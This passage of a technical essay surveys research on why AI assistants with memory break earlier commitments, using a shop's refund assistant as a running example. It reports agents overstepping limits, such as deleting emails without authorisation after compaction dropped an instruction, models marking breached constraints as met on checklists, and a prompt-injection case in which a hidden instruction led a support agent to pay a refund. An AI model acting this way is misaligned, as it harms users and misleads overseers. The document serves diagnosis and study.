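| Recorded | The harness saves the offer of 80 euros | Monday's records contain no such entry |
| Kept | The entry survives compaction and later updates | The entry existed on Monday but is missing or different on Thursday |
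| Retrieved | Thursday's search finds the entry | The entry is in the store but not in the search results |
| Shown | The harness puts the entry into the context | The search found the entry, but the saved context lacks it |
| Used | The model takes the entry into account | Deleting the entry from a copy of the context makes no difference to the replies |
| Obeyed | The reply and any actions comply with the entry | The assistant mentions the 80 euros but offers 60 |

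The system controls the links from "recorded" to "shown", while "used" and "obeyed" depend mostly on the model. A rule in the system prompt doesn't have to be searched for, so if Friday's saved context contains the approval rule, the failure happened after "shown". The 80-euro offer could have been lost at any link.

If each link holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a decision survives all six about 74% of the time. A perfect memory system would fix the first four links and raise this to about 90%, but the remaining failures would look the same to the customer as the ones it fixed.

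### Constraints that summaries leave out

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete emails from her inbox. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on this incident. An agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted user message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions.

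In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%).

The researchers also repeated the experiment with the instruction restated in the first message after compaction, which reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. More than half of the failures were therefore breaks at "kept". In the remaining 13 sessions, the model broke a rule in the newest message. The summary may still have contributed, because at least one summary had redefined the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

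In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations, then compacted the conversations with several models and methods. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. Constraints survived more often when they were repeated or marked as important, but still not reliably.

A separate list worked much better. A small model read each user message and copied any constraint into a registry, which the harness added to the summary. The researchers then asked questions with two possible answers, one of which complied with the constraint. Compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%. That is close to what the models achieved when the constraint appeared immediately before the question, so a record can fix most failures of this kind. But the small model reads only user messages, so it would have missed the 80-euro offer, which the assistant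 made.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) explains that summaries lose such things because writing a summary means predicting what the rest of the session will need. A summary also restates the history in a different voice, which can change what seems settled and how much caution seems warranted. A harness can avoid the prediction by archiving the full history, but then the agent has to look things up, and it has little reason to do so if it doesn't know what is missing. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) found that four recent models reopened archived material after 3.5% to 18.6% of compactions. These figures are lower bounds, and the models may often have had no need to look.

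A search can also miss a relevant entry. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) points out that memory tests usually assume the needed passage resembles the later question. A search for "coffee machine" will probably find the 80-euro offer but may miss a customer's remark about moving house on Friday, even though the move affects where to send a replacement.

### Continuing from a summary or from a fuller history

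Compaction can cause problems even when an agent can look everything up again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that keep their data throughout a task. At 590 points where the harness had compacted the context, they restored the apps to the same state and let the same model, MiniMax-M3, continue from two versions of the history. One still contained the recent exchanges word for word, and the other had the new summary and only the latest exchange. They ran each version several times, for up to five actions each time.

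With the summary, the apps blocked or rejected about 11 more first actions per 100 continuations. The model also repeated more of its earlier calls, especially from the second action onwards. Because the model and the state of the apps were the same, the difference must have come from the context. It is less clear why the summary had this effect. Min and colleagues say it may have omitted information, misdescribed the progress so far, or contained the right information in a form the model did not use well.

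Much of the damage depended on the harness's instructions for writing the summary. The researchers improved these instructions by comparing summaries that led to more blocked and repeated actions with summaries that led to fewer. The table shows the share of AppWorld test tasks each model completed.

| Model | No compaction | OpenClaw's instructions | Improved instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
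| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7% | 46.1% | 84.5% |

The weights stayed the same throughout, so a developer could fix Kimi's drop to 46.1% without a better model. A later study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), found that most compactions add only a little extra work, but a few do severe damage. An engineer investigating a failure should examine the compactions that preceded it, because a good average doesn't rule out severe damage from one of them.

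Some tasks depend less on memory because their progress is visible outside the conversation. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that a coding agent can often continue from a partly finished repository without the conversation that produced it. In the shop, a refund the tool has paid appears in the accounts, but a promise to pay one exists only in the conversation unless the harness saves it.

### Wrong answers with the right memory in the context

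LongMemEval tests recall with 500 questions about long chat histories. According to *UTILMEM* (2026), it covers five abilities: extracting information, combining several sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated facts and declining to answer. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, ran it in 2026 on Qwen3-32B with a system that retrieves past episodes. They sorted the errors into four types:

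- In an omission, retrieval fails and the model admits that it doesn't have the answer.
- A commission, in the usual language of memory research, is a "memory" of something that never happened.
- A distortion, in the same language, is an altered memory of something that did happen.
- In a confabulation, the model answers wrongly although the correct answer is in its context.

This is a third meaning of "confabulation", narrower than NIST's and different from Kim and colleagues'. It is useful here because it separates failures that happen after the "shown" stage from omissions, which happen at "retrieved" or earlier. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya conclude that better retrieval can reduce omissions but will not fix confabulations. Three annotators agreed closely on the labels, so the distinction seems workable. But the system answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, and a stronger model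 might avoid many of the confabulations with the same memory.

In August 2026 the developer of a personal assistant with an external memory described a similar case. When the developer mentioned having completed a course on AI safety, the assistant replied that it hadn't known this and had no memory of earlier conversations. But the saved context of that call contained a sentence the developer had written about the course six days earlier, labelled as part of a past conversation.

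The memory system had therefore worked. The model may have overlooked a passage in a long context, or it may have produced a stock phrase about having no memory. A search of 88 calls with stored memories found only this one denial. The case shows where such a failure can occur, but not why it happened or how common it is.

### A ledger of constraints and two kinds of error

Answering a question about the past usually requires one stored fact, but keeping commitments may require an answer that satisfies a dozen of them at once. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, tested this with a benchmark called DRIFT-BENCH, which keeps a ledger of the constraints collected so far. After each turn, a solver program checks whether any answer could satisfy the whole ledger, and whether the model's answer does.

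In an invented example, Anna, Bob and Carla must each work one day from Monday to Wednesday, all on different days. The user first says that Bob can't work on Tuesday, and then that Anna must work before Carla.

| Ledger | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob not on Tuesday, Anna before Carla | Bob Monday, Anna Tuesday, Carla Wednesday | Correct |
| Bob not on Tuesday, Anna before Carla | Anna Monday, Bob Tuesday, Carla Wednesday | Satisfiable drift |
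| The same, plus "Bob on Tuesday" | Any answer | Contradiction |

In satisfiable drift, the model gives an answer that violates the ledger even though a valid answer exists. In the example, the answer satisfies the newest constraint but violates the older one. In a contradiction, no answer can satisfy the ledger. A program that checks only whether the ledger can be satisfied will detect a contradiction but not satisfiable drift. Despite its name, satisfiable drift does not require change over time, since it can occur in a model's first answer.

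The benchmark has 816 test problems involving schedules, seating plans and logic puzzles. Each lasts four to ten turns and adds one to three constraints per turn. Kawada tested four open models. The table shows the share of turns the models answered correctly when they had to track the constraints on their own, when the prompt included the ledger, and when the harness also checked each answer and allowed up to two retries.

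| Model | No ledger | Ledger in the prompt | Ledger, checks and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 25.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 38.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 53.7% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 50.0% | 62.7% |

The ledger alone helped two models slightly and made two slightly worse. Adding checks and retries helped all four, by up to 15 percentage points over the ledger alone. Depending on the model, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were satisfiable drift. Even with retries, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten.

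The 98–100% figure is less surprising given that Kawada generated the problems so that a valid answer always exists. A contradiction could arise only if the harness recorded a constraint wrongly. In a real shop, a manager and a customer may make incompatible demands, so contradictions would probably be more common.

Much of the fall from 93% to 40% could occur because the model has more constraints to satisfy, even if it gets no worse at keeping old ones. If a model had a 93% chance of satisfying each turn's constraints, however old they were, then after ten turns it would satisfy all of them only 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, of the time. This estimate is rough, since constraints interact.

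### Models that repeat a rule and break it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) uses a separate benchmark with almost the same name, DRIFTBENCH, to test whether models stick to a research brief while a user keeps asking for improvements. Each of the 38 briefs contains five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources, and several banned moves. In the pressure runs, which last six turns, the user asks the model to make its proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add another component.

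After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation, as Ding and colleagues did with their questions. This restatement probe tests whether the model can find and repeat the constraints at the moment its proposal departs from them. Because the full brief was still in the context, the probe does not test whether the model could remember the constraints without seeing them.

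The models restated the constraints almost perfectly. Every final restatement passed the 80% accuracy threshold, except for those cut short by a token limit. Kruthof then counted the pressure runs in which a model restated the brief correctly but broke or stretched at least one hard constraint in its final proposal. Two models judged the proposals separately. The table shows four of the seven models tested.

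| Model | Runs with a breach, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Runs with a breach, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Across all seven models, the range was 7.9% to 93.4% under the first judge and 42.1% to 98.7% under the second. GPT-5.4 did best under both judges, but the worst model differed between them. Pressure lowered adherence by similar amounts under both.

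Most of these breaches were mild. Of the runs counted, Opus scored 91% as stretching a constraint rather than clearly breaking it. A run counts even if it stretches only one constraint. By Opus's scoring, 93% of Llama's runs contained a breach, but Llama failed to satisfy only 15% of the individual constraints under pressure.

Human raters were stricter than the automated judge. Of 486 constraints, they marked 27 as violated and 34 as stretched, while the judge marked none as violated and 26 as stretched. Across the 109 proposals they rated, they found at least one outright violation in 7.7% of those the model wrote in one go and 36.6% of those it wrote under pressure.

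Reminders helped some models. Pausing the conversation twice to go over the brief reduced Qwen3-235B's breach rate from 55% to 36%, but Llama's barely changed, from 93% to 92%. The models' final checklists did not help. In 229 cases, a checklist included a constraint that the judge considered breached. The models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none as a problem.

### Whether the models forgot

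Kawada writes of the models in DRIFT-BENCH, "They forget." Kruthof concludes that forgetting does not explain the breaches in DRIFTBENCH. They use the word differently, which is why they seem to disagree.

In the runs behind the 98–100% figure, Kawada's models could see the ledger. The published procedure gives the model the previous turn's ledger with each new user message and again on retries, and the system prompt instructs it to use the ledger as "committed state". By the last turn there were on average only 11 to 13 constraints, which fit easily into the space allowed. "Forget" therefore means that answers ignored earlier constraints that were still in the context. Kawada also describes an assistant that can list the constraints correctly while its schedule breaks one of them, which is very close to what Kruthof measured.

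In both studies, then, the models had been shown the earlier decisions but still failed, probably for different reasons. In DRIFT-BENCH, gpt-oss-120b with retries solved 87% of the scheduling turns and 36% of the seating turns, although the two kinds of problem had similar numbers of constraints. The constraints were equally visible in both, so finding an arrangement that satisfies them all must account for much of the difficulty. Kawada did not also give the models every constraint in a single message, which would have measured this difficulty directly.

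In DRIFTBENCH, the constraints compete with later requests. A user who asks for another component may seem to be relaxing the budget, and a sensible assistant would ask whether they are. Five of the models breached constraints 282 times and openly renegotiated the constraint in only two of those cases. Kruthof does not settle what mechanism causes the breaches. The probe also can't show whether a model that broke a constraint had considered it, because a model that can repeat a constraint on request may still have given it no weight while writing the proposal.

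### Stories and side questions

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep commitments in interactive stories. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, turns 100 film plots into games in which one model narrates and another plays a character who tries to change the story. The narrator's prompt lists the established facts and the commitments, for example that the hero must be captured before he builds his armour. A third model checks every reply for conflicts with this list, and the first confirmed conflict ends the game.

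With GPT-5.2, the best narrator, 42% of games were still going after 20 turns, which corresponds to a conflict in about 4% of replies. A model that is right in most replies can therefore still fail in most long conversations. The most common problem in every model was a conflict with an established fact, such as a character who is on the bridge in one reply and in a doorway in the next.

Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini an added memory system called HiAgent. The effect depended on the kind of conflict:

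| Games that ended with this kind of conflict | GPT-4o-mini | With added memory |
|---|---|---|
| Broken plot commitment | 26% | 4% |
| Contradicted fact | 60% | 59% |
| Ignored player action | 13% | 38% |

The memory greatly reduced broken plot commitments, but factual conflicts did not change and the narrator ignored the player more often. The researchers suspect that HiAgent's summaries lost the details of what the player had just done. Players who try to break the story are only part of the problem, since 56% of games with a cooperative player also ended in a factual conflict. The prompt may have contributed too, because it made advancing the plot the narrator's "single highest priority", which can compete with consistency much as requests for improvement did in DRIFTBENCH.

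A correct result can also hide mistakes along the way, as in the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found. *NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) tested 32 combinations of model and harness on 144 tasks, and used 306 side questions to check whether they could also identify the rules, sources and updates behind the right answer. As in Kruthof's probe, the answers to these questions did not enter the main task. In one task, only couriers with a verified badge and relay approval are eligible, and a later note makes an ineligible courier look acceptable. A small model, SmolLM2, correctly chose Rina but got all three side questions wrong, including two whose correct answer was also Rina.

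Jia ranked the 32 combinations by task success and then by a score based largely on the side questions, and 31 changed places. The individual results are less reliable than this broad finding. People reviewed 96 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and found that 45 were right and another 15 were unclear. With the reviewed answers corrected, 30 or 31 combinations still changed places.

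### What a record can fix, and when to check the answer

A record can fix breaks at "recorded" and "kept". If the harness always puts the record into the context, it can also fix breaks at "retrieved" and "shown", as the registry in the compaction study did. For the 80-euro offer, the shop could use a list of commitments like Mishra's, which includes promises the assistant made. The harness should add the list to every call about that order and keep it outside the chat history, so that compaction can't remove it.

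The record also has to be correct and current. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that memory agents often rely on information that a later event has made invalid. If the manager raises the offer to 90 euros and the list still contains 80, the assistant may follow the list and give the wrong amount. A similar problem arises when the harness saves a customer's claim as a fact.

Recording a decision does not ensure that the model will follow it. In DRIFT-BENCH, putting the ledger in the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about three points in either direction. Where a breach would cost money or be hard to undo, the harness should therefore check the final answer or action against the record before it takes effect. Checking the record for contradictions or testing whether the model can recall the rule is not enough.

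| Commitment | What can check it |
|---|---|
| Pay 80 euros for the coffee machine | A program compares the amount before the refund tool pays |
| Get approval before paying a refund | The refund tool refuses to run without the manager's approval |
| Get approval before promising a refund | A person or a second model reads the reply before the customer does |
| Use the customer's preferred form of address | A reminder in the context is probably enough |

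Programs are the best way to check precise rules, but many rules are not precise. Kruthof could write programs to check only 104 of the 234 hard constraints in DRIFTBENCH. A second model can check the rest, but it may miss many violations. The automated judge gave a correspondingly low score to only 5 of the 30 proposals in which people found an outright violation. It raised few false alarms, giving low scores to 2 of the 79 proposals in which people found no violation. A team that uses a model as a checker should therefore first measure how many known violations it catches.

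Finding a breach is also easier than repairing it. After DRIFT-BENCH's harness detected that an answer broke a constraint in the ledger, the models then gave a correct answer in 4% to 33% of cases. They were not told which constraint they had broken. A more specific message, such as "You offered 60 euros, but the shop promised 80", might work better, though Kawada did not test this. If the second attempt also fails, the harness should withhold the reply and pass the case to the manager.

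## How to test which part caused a failure

Checking replies against a record may stop the assistant from offering 60 euros again, but the shop still won't know why it did so on Thursday. The transcript contains Monday's offer of 80 euros, the messages in between and Thursday's offer of 60. The transcript would be the same whether a summary dropped Monday's offer or the model received the offer and didn't use it. To find out which happened, someone has to change what the model receives, run it again and see whether the reply changes.

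### What people find in transcripts

Developers usually start with the transcript, and many now have a language model read it for them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made this a research problem and introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. That definition is causal, but the annotators applied it by reading the logs, without correcting the step and running the agents again.

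Language models have had trouble reproducing these labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original methods named the right step 25.5% of the time on one part of Who&When and 8.8% on the other. Later methods have reached 51.6% on one part.

A low score could mean that the models read poorly or that nobody can find the cause by reading. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this on two coding agents by restarting each agent from many points in its own failed runs and estimating its chance of success from each point. If a step caused the failure, the chance of success should drop there. The chance did not drop at 66% of the steps that four leading models had labelled as the mistake, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Models from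 different families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases.

The newest models also reported mistakes in most of the successful runs they read, so a mistake in a failed run may not have caused the failure.

A method can also score well on a benchmark by guessing. Naagarajan and Streif built a set of failed customer-service runs for a simulated airline and shop. On three parts of it, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent had given up and handed the customer to a human. No earlier action had made success impossible, so the labelling rule chose the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. For one of the models tested, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

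This weakness depends on how a benchmark assigns its labels. On the two parts of Who&When, the best rule based only on position scores 12% and 16%. A score of 50% would be impressive there but worthless on the three sets above, so a published accuracy means little without the best position-only score for comparison.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids doubtful labels by creating failures whose cause is known. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the agents continue. It keeps only the errors that turned a success into a failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, with 18 kinds of error. Its labels are much better founded than a reader's opinion, but planted errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones. Each run also has only one known cause, while other failures can have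 several, as when an outdated page and a missing rule together produce a shop's false promise.

### Freezing a run and changing its history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want the same standard for natural failures. They argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should support the claim with an experiment. The experimenter saves the run just before the failure, including the state of its files, databases and programs. The agent then continues from that point several times, with the original history in some runs, an altered one in others, and everything else unchanged.

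They describe four ways to alter the history. The examples apply them to the shop.

| Manipulation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Earlier errors become correct | The assistant's old messages give the real refund period instead of 90 days |
| Provenance swap | The same words come from a different source | The offer of 80 euros comes from the manager instead of the assistant |
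| Placebo history | Harmless text of the same length replaces the real messages | Small talk replaces everything from Tuesday to Thursday |
| Counterfactual injection | An error appears in a run that had none | A note about a 90-day policy appears in a clean context |

Researchers have tried each manipulation before. The role-relabelling experiments described earlier were provenance swaps, and Min and colleagues' comparison of summaries with fuller histories was close to an injection.

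Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite *The Memory Curse* (2026), by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues, in which models played repeated games where each player could gain by acting selfishly. The researchers replaced nearly all of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, while weaker models improved less. Because the history was equally long in both versions, its length cannot explain why the model had stopped cooperating. But the invented records also gave the model a reason to cooperate. The experiment therefore shows that the content of the history mattered, but not which of the real rounds had reduced cooperation.

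Sometimes an agent fails because of earlier changes it made to its environment rather than because of anything in the conversation. *ChainSWE* (2026), by Jin, Tung and colleagues, gives coding agents several bugs to fix in sequence in the same code. In one condition, the harness resets the code before each bug and applies correct fixes for the earlier ones. In the other, the agent works on code that still contains its own earlier changes. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the first condition and 36.5% in the second, and the inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures.

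The shop would face the same difficulty if the assistant had already paid out 60 euros. An experimenter could edit the history so that the assistant had promised and paid 80, but the accounts would still show 60. The assistant would then be reacting to a contradiction created by the edit. To avoid creating one, the experimenter has to restore the run to a point before the payment.

### Identical copies that were wrong

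A saved run may also be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this with a test environment in which tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment or from how they restored it.

Researchers saved a run at 24 points and started five copies from each, all with the same random seed. They compared the copies with each other and with the original run as it continued. The five copies agreed with each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the original at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

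The saved state did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. This is like copying a card game after twelve cards have been dealt, but giving each copy a full deck in the original shuffled order. The copies will all deal the same next card, but it will usually differ from the one the original game deals. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, the copies matched the original at all 24 points, at both failure rates.

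At least one copy with an unchanged history should therefore be compared with the original run, or with a second run that repeats the same steps from the start. Comparing copies only with each other is not enough, and neither is checking the final result. The script retried every failed tool until it worked, so the final grade was the same in every case, even when the sequence of events differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such mismatches would change what a language model does.

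With a rented model, it may be impossible to reproduce a reply exactly. In one test, researchers sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four replies matched, whereas a server they controlled reproduced all 34. The hosted sample is tiny, but others have also found that replies vary even at temperature zero. The shop would therefore have to compare how often the assistant makes the false promise over many runs of each version. If it does so about half the time, a difference between versions would have to be about 30 percentage points to stand out from chance with 20 runs of each, or 10 points with 200 runs of each.

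### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Replay can also test a proposed diagnosis. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, collected failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. They showed each complete run to a second model and told it that the run had failed. This model had to choose one step and one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue alone, five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action:

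repair score = success rate after the changed action − success rate after the original action

The subtraction matters because agents often succeed on a second attempt. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the subtraction, a completely wrong diagnosis could have received credit for these successes.

In one task, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. These are some of the proposed repairs:

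| Model | Changed action | Successes after the change | Successes after the original action | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Refund 12.26 euros instead of 2.66 at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini's repair would have made things worse. Its choice was one step away from the most popular choice, so it would have scored highly on a benchmark that gave credit for coming close to the right step.

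Across 62 failures and 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. With so few failures, no difference between two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, which lowered Haiku's score by about 15 points in a separate test. Five of the failures were never repaired by any model, perhaps because some of these runs contained several independent mistakes.

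Always choosing the last step works poorly here, lowering GPT-6.1 Sol's score from +45.2 to +28.1. Canale and Soulis contrast this with the figures of 67% to 96%, which they call results on "existing suites". That description is too broad, since the figures come from three parts of the set that Naagarajan and Streif built themselves.

A successful repair shows where a run could still have been saved, which may not be where it first went wrong. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step could rescue the run, but neither repair would show whether the model or the system was at fault, because a better model might have looked up the policy unprompted and a better harness might have put it in the context from the start.

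The method also provides little evidence about rare failures, because the researchers kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts. Of the 62 failures, 41 came from the same small model.

### Steps that cause a failure together

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same model choose again at one step, with the same context, instead of inserting a better action. It then lets the run continue, and repeats this many times to measure how often the bad outcome still occurs. It can also change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from that step on.

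In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and give a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, pays the money and writes a confirmation. Rewriting the confirmation doesn't change the outcome, because the money has already been paid. Repeating the payment step doesn't either, because the agent has already decided to pay. But when the agent repeats the decision step, it sometimes refuses the refund.

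It will also sometimes refuse if the run restarts at the order lookup, because every later step, including the decision, then happens again. The harmless lookup would then look like a cause. Shah therefore selects the latest step where choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, and calls it the "point of commitment".

This rule gives one answer even when two steps together cause the failure. Suppose the assistant makes a false promise only if it both saves a wrong note and skips the policy search, and it did both in the observed run. When it redoes either step, it makes the same mistake 30% of the time, whatever it does at the other step.

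| What the assistant chooses again | Chance of a false promise |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 100% |
| One of the two steps | 30% |
| Both steps | 9% |

Changing either step alone removes 70 points, and changing both removes 91, so adding the two separate effects would overstate the total at 140. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each step's effect over the possible orders of changing them. A step removes 70 points if it changes first and 21 (from 30 down to 9) if it changes second, so each step receives 45.5 points. Shah tested the method on an artificial case with the same total, and it estimated 44 points for one step and 45 for the other.

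So far, Shah has checked the method only against artificial cases with a known answer. The computation required rises quickly with the number of steps, because the method has to run many combinations many times. The demonstrations use imitation tools, since actions such as a real refund cannot be repeated a hundred times.

### Swapping the model and the harness

The same arithmetic applies to the question of model or system. Suppose the shop upgrades both its model and its harness, and the share of customer requests the assistant handles correctly rises from 50% to 80%. To see where the gain came from, the shop runs all four combinations on the same requests:

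| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 74% |
| New model | 62% | 80% |

If the shop counts the harness first, the harness adds 24 points and the model adds the remaining 6. If it counts the model first, the model adds 12 and the harness adds 18. Averaging the two orders gives the harness 21 points and the model 9.

The average is a fair convention, but it doesn't measure a true split, because none exists. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the upgrade fixed 30, and neither change broke anything that had worked before. The new harness was necessary for 18 of those fixes, the new model was necessary for 6, and either one would have been enough for the other 6. Those last 6 can't be attributed to one component over the other, so the average gives each component half of them.

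More specific questions have definite answers. The new harness would add 24 points to the model the shop already uses, or 18 points if the shop has already switched to the new model.

### Published swaps

In *CoEvoBench* (2026), leading AI models had 24 hours to improve a small agent by training its model and rewriting its harness. The researchers then swapped parts in 35 of these systems to compare the trained models with a standard instruction-tuned version of the same model, and the new harnesses with reference harnesses. The table shows average scores over five benchmarks.

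| | New harness | Reference harness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 30.2% | 37.8% |
| Newly trained model | 19.8% | 2.6% |

Switching to the reference harness raised the standard model's score by 7.6 points and lowered the trained model's by 17.2. The average effect, −4.8 points, describes neither case. The trained models had learned from runs in one harness, and what they learned did not suit another. In one development run, a trained model at first solved five more tasks than the untrained one. After a change to the harness, it solved four fewer. After retraining in the new harness, it solved four more.

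Other studies change both the model and the harness without testing every combination. In *Co-Harness*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) alternated between improving a harness and training its model, and tested the two together on competition mathematics. Before any training, the average score was 54.2% with a harness designed by people and 58.5% with an automatically improved one. After two rounds of changes to both parts, it reached 78.9%. The harness alone accounts for the first 4.3 points, but the other 20.4 can't be divided between the harness and the model because nobody ran the trained models in the old harness.

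Public leaderboards also make it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared with only one scaffold (another word for a harness), so their scores cannot show how much each contributed. In the small group of runs with enough overlap between models and scaffolds to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. That group had only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. Pairings could still matter in individual cases. With one scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53% of the problems, its best result, while GPT-4o solved only 26%. GPT-4o solved 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds.

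*DeltaScience* (2026), by contrast, found that the harness had a larger effect than the model on scientific tasks. Changing the harness around one model raised its score by 11.0 points, while two changes of model within a harness made differences of 5.1 and 6.0 points. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev (2026), the choice among three harnesses changed success rates by at most 8 points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

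These results can all be true because each depends on what the researchers compared and how they counted. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and including much weaker models in a comparison tends to increase the share of variation attributed to the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) includes the effect of particular pairings of model and harness in its "harness share", but one could just as well add that effect to the model's share. The shop therefore cannot use a claim that "80% of performance comes from the model" to work out which part caused its own failure.

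### Diagnosing the support assistant

For its own diagnosis, the shop needs more than the chat transcript. For every call it should have saved:

- the complete context and the reply
- the model version and settings
- the pages that retrieval returned
- the history before and after each compaction
- every tool call and its result

It also needs a dated history of the memory store that includes the source of each note. During the tests, a mock refund tool should replace the real one so that repeated runs don't issue real refunds.

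To trace the source of the 90-day refund policy, the shop should start with the first reply that mentioned it, because later replies may have copied it. What to test depends on the context the model had when it wrote that first reply.

| What the context contains | Test | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| An old page or a note that says 90 days | Remove it and run the call again | If the claim disappears, the page or note was a cause |
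| The correct policy and no mention of 90 days | Run the same context with another model | If the other model answers correctly, the original model is the likely fault |
| No refund policy at all | Add the current page, as in the right-document test | If the answer is now correct, the missing page was a cause |

Suppose the context contained a note reading "Refund period: 90 days", and the shop ran four versions of the call 20 times each:

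| Version | Replies that promised 90 days |
|---|---|
| Original context | 18 of 20 |
| Without the note | 1 of 20 |
| With the note marked as a customer's unchecked claim | 4 of 20 |
| Original context, different model | 17 of 20 |

Given these results, replacing the model would have helped very little. The shop should delete the note and start recording where its notes come from. The memory store's history should then show whether a customer made the claim or the assistant invented it. If the assistant invented it, the model made the original error and the memory store preserved it.

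To find out why the assistant stopped asking for approval, the shop should read what the manager wrote during the week before running any test. If the manager told the assistant to stop asking about small refunds, the assistant may have done nothing wrong. Otherwise, the shop should check whether Friday's context still contains the approval rule. If the rule is missing, the harness left it out, and the shop can restore it in a copy of the context and rerun the assistant to see whether the omission was enough to cause the failure.

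If the rule is there, the model received it and did not follow it. Asking the model to restate the rule, as in Kruthof's experiment, would show only that it can find it. The shop can learn more by extending the earlier test with filler text to several versions of Friday's context:

| Version of Friday's context | What it means if the assistant asks for approval again |
|---|---|
| Harmless messages of the same length replace the earlier ones | Something in the earlier messages led it away from the rule |
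| The earlier messages show it asking for approval every time | It had been copying its own lapses |
| Only the system prompt and the new request remain | The history mattered, through either its content or its length |
| Unchanged, but with another model | The original model is more easily led away from the rule |

If a cleaner history and a different model each bring the requests back, the shop has two possible repairs and can't attribute the failure to one part alone. The same was true of the six requests that either upgrade would have fixed.

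For the offers of 80 and 60 euros, the shop has to explain why the assistant arrived at a different amount on Thursday and why Monday's promise did not prevent it.

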